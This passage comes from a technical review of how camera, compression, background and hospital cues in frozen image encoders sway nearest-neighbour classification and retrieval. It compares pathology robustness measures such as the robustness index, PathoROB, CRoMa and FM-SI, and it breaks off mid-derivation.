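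Ramos and colleagues later revised this test. They gave every encoder the same resizing and cropping, applied the mask after cropping, and raised the masked share to 95%. The differences between types of training became smaller, and self-supervised encoders scored highest on some camera attributes. For predicting the manufacturer, where chance is 11%, every CLIP-type encoder exceeded 20% and some passed 30%, while no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. Image preparation therefore partly explains why self-supervised encoders had low camera scores in the first version.

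A camera attribute could be readable from an embedding and still have little effect on distance. To test for an effect, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of a photograph's nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), this time using whole, unmasked photographs. By chance, about 50% of the neighbours would match.

| Encoder | Training | 10 nearest | 25 nearest | 50 nearest |
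|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | image-text pairs | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | image-text pairs | 58.6% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | labels | 56.8% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| ViT-H/14 | labels | 52.8% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | self-supervised | 58.0% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | self-supervised | 54.0% | 53.6% | 52.9% |

The table comes from the original version. The revision changed the first figure to 70.0% for CLIP and 54.1% for DINOv2. With CLIP, seven of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours typically came from the same type of camera as the photograph itself. If the two camera types are equally common, a photograph from the same type was 2.3 times as likely to be among the ten as one from the other type with CLIP, but only 1.2 times as likely with DINOv2.

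Camera traces may not explain all of this. People photograph different things with phones than with larger cameras, and the collection begins years before smartphones were common, so camera type also correlates with year. Ramos and colleagues found that camera probes became more accurate when less of the image was masked, which suggests that content reveals something about the camera. An encoder that groups photographs by content would then also group them partly by camera. Similarly, in pathology, tissue images from the same hospital tend to be neighbours.

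### Giving one class the query's compression

Processing settings allow a cleaner test because the same photograph can be saved in several ways. Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet images with kNN ($k = 10$) and compared five designs, choosing the settings of the labelled images separately for each query.

| Labelled images of the query's class | Labelled images of other classes | Which class the setting favours |
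|---|---|---|
| same setting as the query | same setting as the query | neither |
| a different setting | a different setting | neither |
| random settings | random settings | neither |
| same setting as the query | a different setting | the right class |
| a different setting | same setting as the query | the wrong classes |

Suppose that changing the setting moves every embedding by the same vector $\delta$, perpendicular to the directions that separate the content of images. By the distance formula, a labelled image whose setting differs from the query's is then farther from the query by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ in squared distance. If all labelled images have the different setting, they all move away equally and their order stays the same. If only the right class's images have it, a wrong-class image becomes the nearest whenever the right class's lead in squared distance was smaller than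 $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The last two designs therefore measure how often the lead is small enough for a processing trace to overturn it.

For some encoders, the results of these two designs differed greatly. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no effect. CLIP-type encoders were the most affected, followed by some label-trained encoders, mainly ConvNeXt models. Self-supervised encoders changed least. The results were similar on iNaturalist with a single nearest neighbour.

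In one example from a CLIP-type ConvNeXt-L, four of the query's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when all images had the same compression. That number rose to eight when only the right class shared the query's compression, and fell to two when only the other classes shared it. Ramos and colleagues chose this example from one of the most affected encoders, so it shows how the effect works but is weak evidence of its typical size. In the ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues trained with their default recipe, results for the last two compression conditions differed by only 2.7 points.

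The last two designs are deliberate extremes. No real collection would save every image of one class with one setting and all other images with another, separately for each query. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such a situation could still arise for a particular query. For example, one class might come largely from a single website that compresses its pictures the same way.

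Assigning compression settings at random is more realistic. Accuracy was then typically slightly lower than when all images had the same setting, and about the same as when every labelled image had a different setting from the query. This is the balanced case from the two-feature example. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so with six settings, roughly 210 images of each class share the query's setting. Even if the neighbours came only from those images, every class would be well represented. Encoding the setting therefore harms kNN mainly when the setting is correlated with the class in the labelled set. Robustness studies usually just compress the query differently from the labelled images, and such a test would miss most of the problem.

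Such traces are useful when a classifier is meant to detect them. kNN classifiers on CLIP embeddings can recognise computer-generated images, and Ramos and colleagues suspect that this ability has the same origin as the sensitivity to processing.

### Finding the same object with another camera

Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs, the PairCams dataset, to test camera traces without differences in content. Each pair shows one object or scene from the same angle under the same conditions, photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Nearly all the phones date from 2018 or later, and the cameras from 2014 or earlier.

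The task was to find the other photograph of the pair by taking the query's nearest neighbour. In the first version, all the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, as the right answer did. In the second, they came from the same type of camera as the query. The right answer was the same photograph in both versions, so any difference in the results came from the wrong candidates.

All the encoders did better when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query. The difference was largest for CLIP-type encoders and small for most self-supervised ones. One CLIP-type encoder was almost always right when the camera types differed, but its accuracy fell below 85% when the wrong candidates shared the query's camera type. In each error, it placed a photograph of something else closer to the query than a nearly identical view of the same object.

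This is stronger evidence than the Flickr neighbours, because it can't be explained by people photographing different subjects with phones than with cameras. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a single trace, since two cameras can differ in colour, sharpness and depth of field as well as in compression, and some of these differences are visible. The second version is also an extreme case, because a real collection would contain wrong candidates from both types of camera.

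### Evidence from backgrounds

There is much less direct evidence about backgrounds. The Waterbirds results in the previous sections come from zero-shot classifiers, linear probes, adapters and fully trained networks. No one seems to have published worst-group kNN accuracy on Waterbirds for DINOv2 or DINOv3, although kNN is a standard way to evaluate such encoders on ImageNet. Zaazou and Thomas's map of CLIP embeddings, in which birds clustered by background before type, suggests that CLIP at least would have a large gap. However, a two-dimensional map can distort distances, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

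The missing experiment would take little compute because the embeddings need to be computed only once. A researcher could run kNN with all 4,795 labelled images, then with 56 from each group. A third run could use 224 images drawn in the original proportions, to control for the smaller total. Comparing the two smaller runs would show how much of the gap comes from unequal group sizes. Any gap that remained with equal groups would come from the distances themselves or from differences in how hard the groups are to classify.

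There is more evidence on recognising individual animals, where a system searches labelled photographs for the same animal. The background often helps, because a photographer may take many pictures of one animal in a single encounter, all with the same scenery, light and camera. If a benchmark splits these pictures at random, the nearest neighbour of a test image may be an almost identical picture from the same encounter. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), a collection covering about 10,000 animals, warns that this inflates accuracy. It therefore separates images by time where dates are known, and keeps visually similar images on the same side of the split.

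This is a naturally occurring version of the design in which only the correct class shares the query's setting. The cue raises the benchmark score but doesn't help when the same animal appears elsewhere. A correct match alone doesn't show which part of the image produced it. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that retrieval scores on whole images can partly reflect backgrounds or silhouettes tied to an individual.

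*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested frozen encoders on a similar benchmark, in which they identified dwarf statues, some of them nearly identical. DINOv2 misidentified 116 of the test photographs and CLIP misidentified 289. For each of 1,157 test photographs, the researchers then withheld all labelled pictures by the same photographer to measure how much the benchmark depends on them. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 81.8%.

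The 12.4-point drop is an upper estimate of how much shared light, camera and surroundings had helped, because the withheld pictures also showed the statue itself from similar angles. Comparing it with the drop from removing equally many pictures of the same statue by other photographers might give a smaller estimate. Withholding a photographer also removes that person's pictures of other statues, which share the same camera and might otherwise have produced wrong matches. So the test doesn't measure how often such cues mislead DINOv2. Measuring that would require a labelled set that contains the photographer's pictures of other statues but none of the right one.

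## How can one tell whether the cue outweighs the content?

Encoders usually record both the content that defines a class and some nuisance attributes, so it helps to know which has more influence on the embedding. Researchers have developed several measures of this, mostly for tissue slides, where the nuisance attribute is the hospital. Laboratories differ slightly in how they cut, stain and scan thin sections of tissue, which leaves traces unrelated to the patient's disease. A scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process at once, so researchers cut it into small patches and embed each one separately, generally with encoders pretrained on millions of such patches.

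### What a hospital probe shows

The simplest measure is the accuracy of an attribute probe, compared with chance. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on separate sets of lung cancer slides from five sources and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, then tested them on new patients. For most of the nine encoders, a linear probe predicted the source of a lung patch with over 90% accuracy, where chance is 20%, and it was almost perfect on the lymph nodes. Recolouring every patch to a common stain lowered accuracy, but for most encoders it stayed above 80% on the lung patches and 97% on the lymph nodes.

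High accuracy in predicting a cue from embeddings doesn't show that the cue affects other classification tasks. To test whether it does, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes to detect tumours in lymph nodes. In one training set, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In the most extreme one, all tumour patches came from one hospital and all normal patches from the other. The test set always reversed this extreme pairing. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training to below the 50% expected from guessing with the most extreme training set. But the strength of the hospital signal didn't predict which encoders would do worst. Newer encoders generally carried a stronger signal, yet UNI and Virchow, two of the newer ones, were slightly more accurate than older ones when hospital and tissue type were only partly correlated in training.

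A linear probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how far a cue moves the embedding. Shrinking the spurious coordinate and its noise in the two-feature example leaves a linear probe for the background just as accurate, but the background then has little effect on which images are neighbours.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, found a similar mismatch with scanners. They trained linear probes to identify which of five scanners had produced a slide and tested them on a different collection of patients. Accuracy ranged from 98.6% for the encoder Hibou-L to 100% for Phikon-v2. They then trained classifiers to predict the survival of patients with bowel cancer, and compared the predictions for different slides and scans of the same tumour. With Hibou-L, the predictions agreed for only about 75% of patients, the lowest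 figure among the eight encoders, although its scanner probe was the least accurate. Six of the others reached 85 to 91%. In predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Hibou-L was about as consistent as the best encoders. How much a cue matters therefore depends on the task as well as the encoder, and probe accuracies this close to 100% are little use for ranking encoders.

### Comparing neighbours by class and by hospital

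Distances between embeddings allow a more direct comparison, because both content and cue affect them. Kömen and colleagues measured the distance from one tumour patch to other patches. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number, the robustness index. For each patch $i$ they found the set $\mathcal{N}_{50}(i)$ of its 50 nearest neighbours. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital. With $y$ for the class and $c$ for the hospital,

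$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_{50}(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_{50}(i)} \mathbf{1}[c_j = c_i]}.$$

An index value above 1 means that neighbours share the class more often than they share the hospital. The researchers used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches cover five types of cancer and five tissue sources, in 20 of the 25 possible combinations. The index treats each source as a hospital, although only two are hospitals and the others are organisations that collect or supply tissue.

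Of the ten pathology encoders, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and the encoder UNI2-h both scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. If all neighbours had the right class and the hospital made no difference, the ratio on this dataset would be about 4. De Jong and colleagues write that it would go to infinity for an encoder that ignored the hospital completely, but some neighbours would still come from the same hospital by chance. If all neighbours came from the same hospital and the class made no difference, the ratio would be about 0.25. On that scale, Virchow2's 1.2 is only slightly better than neutral. An encoder that recorded neither class nor hospital would score 1, so a value near 1 doesn't indicate how useful the embeddings are.

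De Jong and colleagues also examined why kNN classifiers make mistakes. For each misclassified patch, they looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. They restricted this test to breast and colon cancer, which all five hospitals had supplied, so that one in five of these neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital if the hospital didn't matter. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from that hospital.

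Logistic regression, which could in principle learn to ignore the hospital, tended to misclassify the same patches on which kNN made hospital-related errors. This is only weak evidence that logistic regression relied on the hospital, because the shared errors could come from unclear patches, which are hard for any classifier. In an embedding organised by hospital, the wrong-class neighbours of an unclear patch would come mostly from its own hospital, so kNN's errors on it would look hospital-related.

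High class accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on a spurious cue. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2 embeddings predicted the type of cancer with 83.0% accuracy and the hospital with 99.3%, both the highest of any encoder in the study. Because five combinations of cancer and hospital are missing from the data, knowing the hospital helps somewhat in guessing the cancer. De Jong and colleagues suspect that high accuracy may rest partly on hospital features.

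### The PathoROB index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced a different robustness index in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It belongs to PathoROB, a public benchmark with four datasets that cover 28 classes of tissue and 34 hospitals. The index considers only two kinds of neighbour. A content match has the same class as the patch but comes from a different hospital. A hospital match comes from the same hospital but has a different class. Neighbours that share both or neither don't count, because they can't show whether class or hospital brought them close. If $C$ and $H$ are the numbers of content and hospital matches among the $k$ nearest neighbours of all patches, then

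$$\text{PathoROB index} = \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

The index runs from 0 to 1. When equal numbers of both kinds are available in the dataset, 0.5 is neutral.

The two robustness indices share a name, but their values can't be compared. The older ratio is $(B+C)/(B+H)$, where $B$ is the number of neighbours that match in both class and hospital. Suppose that, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours match in both, 10 are content matches, 5 are hospital matches and 5 match in neither. The PathoROB index is 10/15, or 0.67, and the older ratio is 40/35, or 1.14. If only 3 neighbours match in both and 32 in neither, the PathoROB index is still 0.67, but the older ratio rises to 1.63.

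Papers report both kinds of value for the same encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) lists a robustness index of 1.20 for Virchow2, taken from de Jong and colleagues. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives it a PathoROB index of 0.861, averaged over three datasets. Because these are different kinds of value, the lower number doesn't mean that Virchow2 did worse.

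For any given set of neighbours, the two measures agree on which side of neutral an encoder falls, because both cross that point when $C = H$. Yet UNI2-h had a ratio of 0.93, slightly on the hospital's side, and an average PathoROB index of 0.757, well on the side of content. The difference must come from the images and the number of neighbours in each study, so whether hospital outweighs content depends on these as well as on the encoder.

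### What PathoROB found

All 20 encoders in the benchmark showed robustness deficits, but to very different degrees. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, for example, reports average scores of 0.470 for Phikon-v2 and 0.800 for H-optimus-0. Linear probes could predict the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works.

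The version of PathoROB in *Nature Communications* (2026) also tests the embeddings in predictions for patches and whole slides, searches for similar cases, and clustering, which groups images without labels. It found that less robust encoders could cause major diagnostic errors, and that more robust ones reduced the risk without eliminating it. BIFOLD describes one case in which a classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

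Searches and clustering depend directly on distances between embeddings, so a strong hospital signal affects them even if nobody trains a classifier. In two-dimensional maps of lymph-node patches, the patches separated first by hospital with Phikon-v2, but with Virchow2 they separated first into normal and tumour tissue, and by hospital only within each tissue type.

However, some retrieval tests can fail to reveal a strong cue. In one task in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, encoders had to find the same spot of tissue, recorded by a different scanner, among 256 candidates. Phikon-v2 succeeded 85.8% of the time and Virchow2 85.4%, despite their very different PathoROB scores. The candidates apparently all came from the same scanner. If a scanner shifts every candidate's embedding in the same direction, their ranking hardly changes, just as a uniform change of compression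 did little harm to kNN classifiers. Ordinary accuracy can also fail to reveal a cue. Fine-tuning raised Phikon-v2's average PathoROB index from 0.470 to 0.836, but none of the seven encoders in the study gained or lost more than half a point in average kNN accuracy on the classes.

### Why most patches may not count

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) criticised the PathoROB index for leaving out many patches in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. The problem is greatest on Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset of 20,400 patches of normal and tumour lymph node tissue from two hospitals. Only 10 to 46% of Camelyon patches counted towards the index, depending on the encoder.

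The cause is the way PathoROB chooses $k$. It finds the $k$ that gives each encoder's kNN classifier its best class predictions, then uses the median of these values for all encoders. A patch's nearest neighbours mostly share both its class and its hospital, as did 86 to 93% of the selected neighbours on Camelyon. These neighbours make class predictions accurate, so the procedure selects a small $k$, here 11, but the index then excludes them. For a typical encoder, the nearest patch that shared only the class or only the hospital was about the 149th-closest.

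UNI's score of 0.108 on Camelyon therefore comes from 9.6% of the patches, or about 1,960. Encoders are also hard to compare when each score comes from a different set of patches. The problem is much smaller on two other PathoROB datasets, where $k$ is 61 and 71. At least 67% of patches counted on Tolkach-ESCA, a dataset of oesophageal tissue, and at least 99% counted on a TCGA dataset covering four cancer types.

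Grisi and colleagues also objected that counting neighbours ignores how close they are and that a single total hides differences between patches. To test how much closeness matters, they gave nearer neighbours more weight in the index. On Camelyon, no encoder's score changed by more than 0.07, and the ranking of encoders stayed almost the same. Weighting had little effect partly because few patches had both a content match and a hospital match among their 11 neighbours.

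### A margin for each patch

To score every patch, Grisi and colleagues replaced the fixed number of neighbours with a search that goes as far out as necessary. Their cross-confounder robustness margin, or CRoMa, uses the five nearest content matches and the five nearest hospital matches, leaving out patches from the same slide. Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If $d_C(i)$ and $d_H(i)$ are patch $i$'s average distances to the two sets, then

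$$\text{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d_H(i) - d_C(i)}{d_H(i) + d_C(i)}.$$

Suppose a tumour patch is on average 0.20 away from its five nearest tumour patches at other hospitals, and 0.30 away from its five nearest normal patches at its own hospital. Its margin is $0.10/0.50 = 0.20$. If the two distances were swapped, the margin would be −0.20, and the hospital would outweigh the content. Doubling all distances doesn't change the margin, so uniformly spreading out the embeddings can't improve an encoder's score.

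In the two-feature example without noise, a waterbird on land has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to landbirds on land and −0.6 to waterbirds on water. The distances are 0.4 and 1.6, so the margin is $(0.4 - 1.6)/2 = -0.6$. Despite this negative margin, nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers are both 84% accurate in every group with unit noise and equal groups. A negative margin therefore indicates how easily the cue could mislead a classifier if the cue were correlated with the class in the labelled data, but it does not predict errors.

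The table gives results on Camelyon for selected encoders. The class and hospital columns show the balanced accuracy of kNN classifiers trained to predict each.

| Encoder | Class | Hospital | PathoROB index | Patches that count | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below 0 | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
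| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.774 | 46.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% | −0.14 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.478 | 19.8% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0.664 | 17.2% | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
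| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

The median margins of the 20 pathology encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. A margin of 0.20 means that the hospital matches are 1.5 times as far away as the content matches. At −0.44, they are 0.39 times as far away. CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L predict the class equally well but are near opposite ends of this range, so class accuracy is a poor guide to the balance between content and cue.

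The median can hide patches where the hospital outweighs the content. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the hospital outweighs or equals the content for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. With all 20 encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin on all three datasets. A small share of bad patches is enough to make this average negative. On the oesophagus dataset, it was negative with GenBio-PathFM even though only 3.8% of patches had margins at or below zero. Some of these patches may be unclear or mislabelled, which would also place them closer to the other class.

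Mascaret, a version of Midnight-12k fine-tuned for robustness, is an exception in a later list of 25 pathology encoders on the page of the team's software *croma*. Its worst tenth averages 0.01 on the oesophagus dataset, though the average is still negative on the other two datasets.

For comparison, Grisi and colleagues tested a base-sized DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs. Its median margin on Camelyon was 0.05, higher than those of 11 pathology encoders. This doesn't make it a better choice for pathology, because it predicted both the hospital and the class less accurately than any of the 20 pathology encoders. Its embeddings probably contain less information about both. On the TCGA dataset, its median margin was 0.01, and only one pathology encoder had a lower one.

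### Do the scores predict losses in accuracy?

A score for embeddings is most useful if it predicts how a classifier built on them will behave. Grisi and colleagues checked for this link with a test from PathoROB. They trained linear probes to predict the class while increasing the correlation between class and hospital from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1. They kept the number of training patches and the overall share of each class and hospital constant. They tested every probe on balanced data, so they could trace a fall in accuracy to the correlation.

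They measured the fall relative to the accuracy above chance. If $a(V)$ is the accuracy at correlation $V$ and $\pi$ is chance, the change is

$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - \pi},$$

averaged over all values of $V$. PathoROB's original summary divides by $a(0)$ instead. With two classes, a fall from 95% to 79.2% and a fall from 60% to 50% then both count as a loss of about 17%. By the newer formula the first is a loss of 35% and the second a loss of 100%, since nothing better than guessing remains.

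Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when they are reversed, was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on the other two datasets. It was lower, between 0.64 and 0.85, on patches from hospitals absent from training, where accuracy also depends on how well a probe generalizes to a new hospital. The PathoROB index had almost equally high correlations, from 0.86 to 0.92, on hospitals included in training. CRoMa therefore adds little to the older index for ranking encoders, and its main advantage is that it shows which patches are at risk.

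These correlations apply to probes trained with a penalty on large weights, whose strength the researchers chose by validation accuracy. Such a penalty favours cues that move the embedding far, which may partly explain why a distance-based measure predicts the losses. An unpenalised probe could behave differently. In the two-feature example, shrinking the spurious coordinate to a tenth of its size raises the margin from −0.6 to 0.92, but an unpenalised linear discriminant keeps its 71-point group gap.

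On Camelyon, a much simpler score, the accuracy of a kNN classifier at predicting the hospital, ranked the encoders almost as CRoMa did. It had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin and −0.95 with the PathoROB index. The easier the hospital was to predict, the more it outweighed the content. This qualifies the objection that an attribute probe shows only whether a cue is present.

The objection still holds for linear probes, because the −0.94 comes from a kNN probe. Like CRoMa, a kNN probe depends on which patches are close. It gets the hospital wrong when most of a patch's neighbours come from the other hospital, and most of those neighbours are content matches, since nearly all neighbours share the patch's class. A linear probe's accuracy has no such direct connection to distance. For example, the hospital was easiest to predict from Hibou-L's embeddings with kNN on Camelyon,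 while the scanner was hardest to predict from them with the linear probes of Henriksen and colleagues, although the two tests also differed in attribute and slides.

Even a kNN probe for the hospital is reliable only when the encoders encode the class about equally well, as the 20 pathology encoders do on Camelyon. DINOv2, which Grisi and colleagues left out of the correlation, doesn't fit the pattern. Its hospital accuracy was nearly the same as CONCHv1.5's, but its median margin was 0.05, compared with 0.19 for CONCHv1.5.

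Encoders that turn a whole slide into one embedding provide another counterexample. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, kNN classifiers predicted the hospital with 99.5% accuracy from both MOOZY and Prov-GigaPath embeddings, but predicted cancer with 97.1% accuracy from MOOZY and 71.6% from Prov-GigaPath. The median margin was −0.02 for MOOZY and −0.41 for Prov-GigaPath. As the correlation rose, linear probes lost an average of 6.5% of their above-chance accuracy with MOOZY and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath.

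### From patches to whole slides

A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, so a classifier has to combine the embeddings of many patches. How it combines them also affects robustness, so a robust patch encoder doesn't guarantee a robust diagnosis.

Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, proposed a measure for slides that needs no class labels. They average the patch embeddings of each slide, reduce the averages to a two-dimensional map, and compute how tightly slides from the same hospital cluster there. For a slide whose average distance is $a$ to slides from its own hospital and $b$ to those from the nearest other hospital, the standard clustering score is

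$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average over all slides, called the Foundation Model Silhouette Index (FM-SI), is near 0 when the hospitals overlap and near 1 when they form separate clusters.

On 621 skin-tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals, the score ranged from 0.028 for the encoder KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. Across eight encoders, its correlation with de Jong and colleagues' ratio had a strength of 0.890. But slides can also cluster by hospital because the hospitals treat different patients. Here, one hospital supplied 73 slides of leiomyoma, a benign tumour, and the other only 31. The score doesn't use class labels, so it can't separate that difference from the effects of staining and scanning. It also depends on a two-dimensional map, which may distort distances.

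Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested how well such scores predict the accuracy of slide classifiers. They computed FM-SI and the robustness index for six encoders, then trained classifiers with two methods of combining patches. As in the tests on patches, they increased the correlation between class and hospital in the training data and kept the test set balanced. They then averaged each classifier's balanced accuracy over the range of correlations.

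The two encoders with the best embedding scores, CONCH and KEEP, also had the best classifiers on average. With ABMIL, which takes a learned weighted average of the patches, they scored 85.0% and 76.5%. KAIKO had the strongest hospital signal and the lowest average, 67.3%. However, KEEP scored only 54.8% on the lymph-node slides, the worst of the six encoders. A good overall score may therefore not predict how well an encoder performs on a particular task. The score also combines skill at classifying tissue with resistance to the cue, so an encoder can score badly just because it classifies the tissue poorly.

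The method of combining patches made a smaller difference. ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL, a transformer that also models relations between patches, for five of the six encoders. Its average advantage was 1.2 points.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on which labels are available and whether the aim is to compare encoders or check a particular classifier.

| Measure | Labels needed | Best use |
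|---|---|---|
| Linear attribute probe | hospital | checking whether the cue is present at all |
| kNN attribute probe | hospital | comparing encoders that predict the class about equally well |
| FM-SI | hospital | a first check of slides without class labels |
| Ratio of de Jong and colleagues | class and hospital | comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of neighbours |
| PathoROB index | class, hospital and slide | comparing encoders, if most patches count |
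| CRoMa | class, hospital and slide | finding the patches at risk |
| Training with increasing correlation | class and hospital, with enough images of every combination | measuring how much a particular type of classifier loses |
| Repeated scans of the same tissue | which scans belong together | checking whether a finished classifier gives consistent predictions |

The PathoROB index and CRoMa suit a kNN classifier because it depends directly on distances. They are a useful first screen for a linear probe, but its result also depends on the penalty and the labelled data, so training it with increasing correlation between the cue and the label is a more reliable test. Repeated scans can show that the scanner changes a prediction, but consistent predictions may still be wrong.

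The measures that use both labels also need images of more than one class from the same hospital. Otherwise, no patch would have a hospital match, so CRoMa would be undefined and the PathoROB index would be 1 for any encoder with at least one content match to count. TCGA's source codes can cause this problem because each one stands for a combination of institution and cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* points out. A researcher therefore has to merge the codes that belong to the same institution before using them as hospital labels.

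Unequal numbers of possible matches also distort the scores. In a set of prostate biopsies with six grades and two hospitals, each slide had 250 possible content matches and 1,250 possible hospital matches. The larger number alone would tend to make the nearest hospital matches closer, so Grisi and colleagues compared the grades two at a time. The oesophagus dataset has a similar imbalance, with 1,000 possible content matches and 2,500 hospital matches per patch. An encoder that recorded neither class nor hospital would have a PathoROB index of about 0.29 there, so the usual neutral point of 0.5 doesn't apply.

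All these measures except repeated scans require someone to name the cue in advance. A hospital label also combines several causes, such as the stain, the scanner and the mix of patients. Separating them requires more labels or a designed dataset such as PLISM, in which researchers stained sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines.

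## Do larger or newer encoders solve the problem?

Larger encoders with more pretraining usually reach higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on the best frozen embeddings does as well as networks trained specifically to improve accuracy on the rare groups. But much of the improvement comes from recognising the birds better. The embedding can still encode the background, and a classifier may rely on it when the bird is hard to recognise.

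### The case for better encoders

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, trained linear classifiers on frozen Waterbirds embeddings from 18 encoders. Some encoders were pretrained on ImageNet labels, some on SWAG (photographs labelled with hashtags), and others on SWAG and then ImageNet. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then plain accuracy over the test images.

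| Encoder | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 / 85.1 | – | – |
| RegNetY 32GF (convolutional) | 67.2 / 83.5 | 83.0 / 93.1 | 85.7 / 93.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3 / 83.4 | 74.9 / 87.1 | 77.8 / 88.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7 / 83.3 | 78.9 / 90.6 | 87.1 / 94.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1 / 93.1 | 90.1 / 95.2 |

Size made little difference among encoders trained only on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, scored 67.1% on the worst group, slightly below ResNet-50. Pretraining on SWAG instead of ImageNet raised the RegNetY's score by 16 points, and larger encoders then gained more.

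The best score, 90.1%, is slightly above the 89.2% for group DRO, which trains a whole network with group labels to reduce its loss on the worst group. The comparison favours the frozen encoder, because group DRO used a ResNet-50, a much smaller network. Mehta and colleagues trained their classifiers without group labels, but needed some to choose the learning rate and penalty by worst-group accuracy.

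Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured the quality of the embeddings separately from the classifier. They fitted a new final layer on held-out images with equal numbers from every group, so the background no longer predicted the class. When they trained all the layers of ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With the new final layer, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved the final layer, and its embeddings were no better than those from ordinary training.

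Pretraining had a much larger effect on the embeddings. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached 56%, compared with 85 to 94% after four kinds of pretraining. A large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored highest, at 97.2%, after further training on Waterbirds. With frozen encoders, the best ConvNeXt reached 94% and a ResNet-50 reached 88.2%. Mehta and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50 scored only 69.7%, so changing how the classifier is trained can help almost as much as using a far larger encoder.

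Evidence for other types of encoder is similar. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds for a frozen base-sized DINOv2, and 95.8% after further training. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP encoders were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from images that only contained a misleading cue.

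### Why Waterbirds can flatter an encoder

An encoder that represents birds more clearly can raise worst-group accuracy even if it records the background just as strongly. To show this in the two-feature example, let the core coordinate have strength $c$,

$$x_c = c\,y + \varepsilon_c,$$

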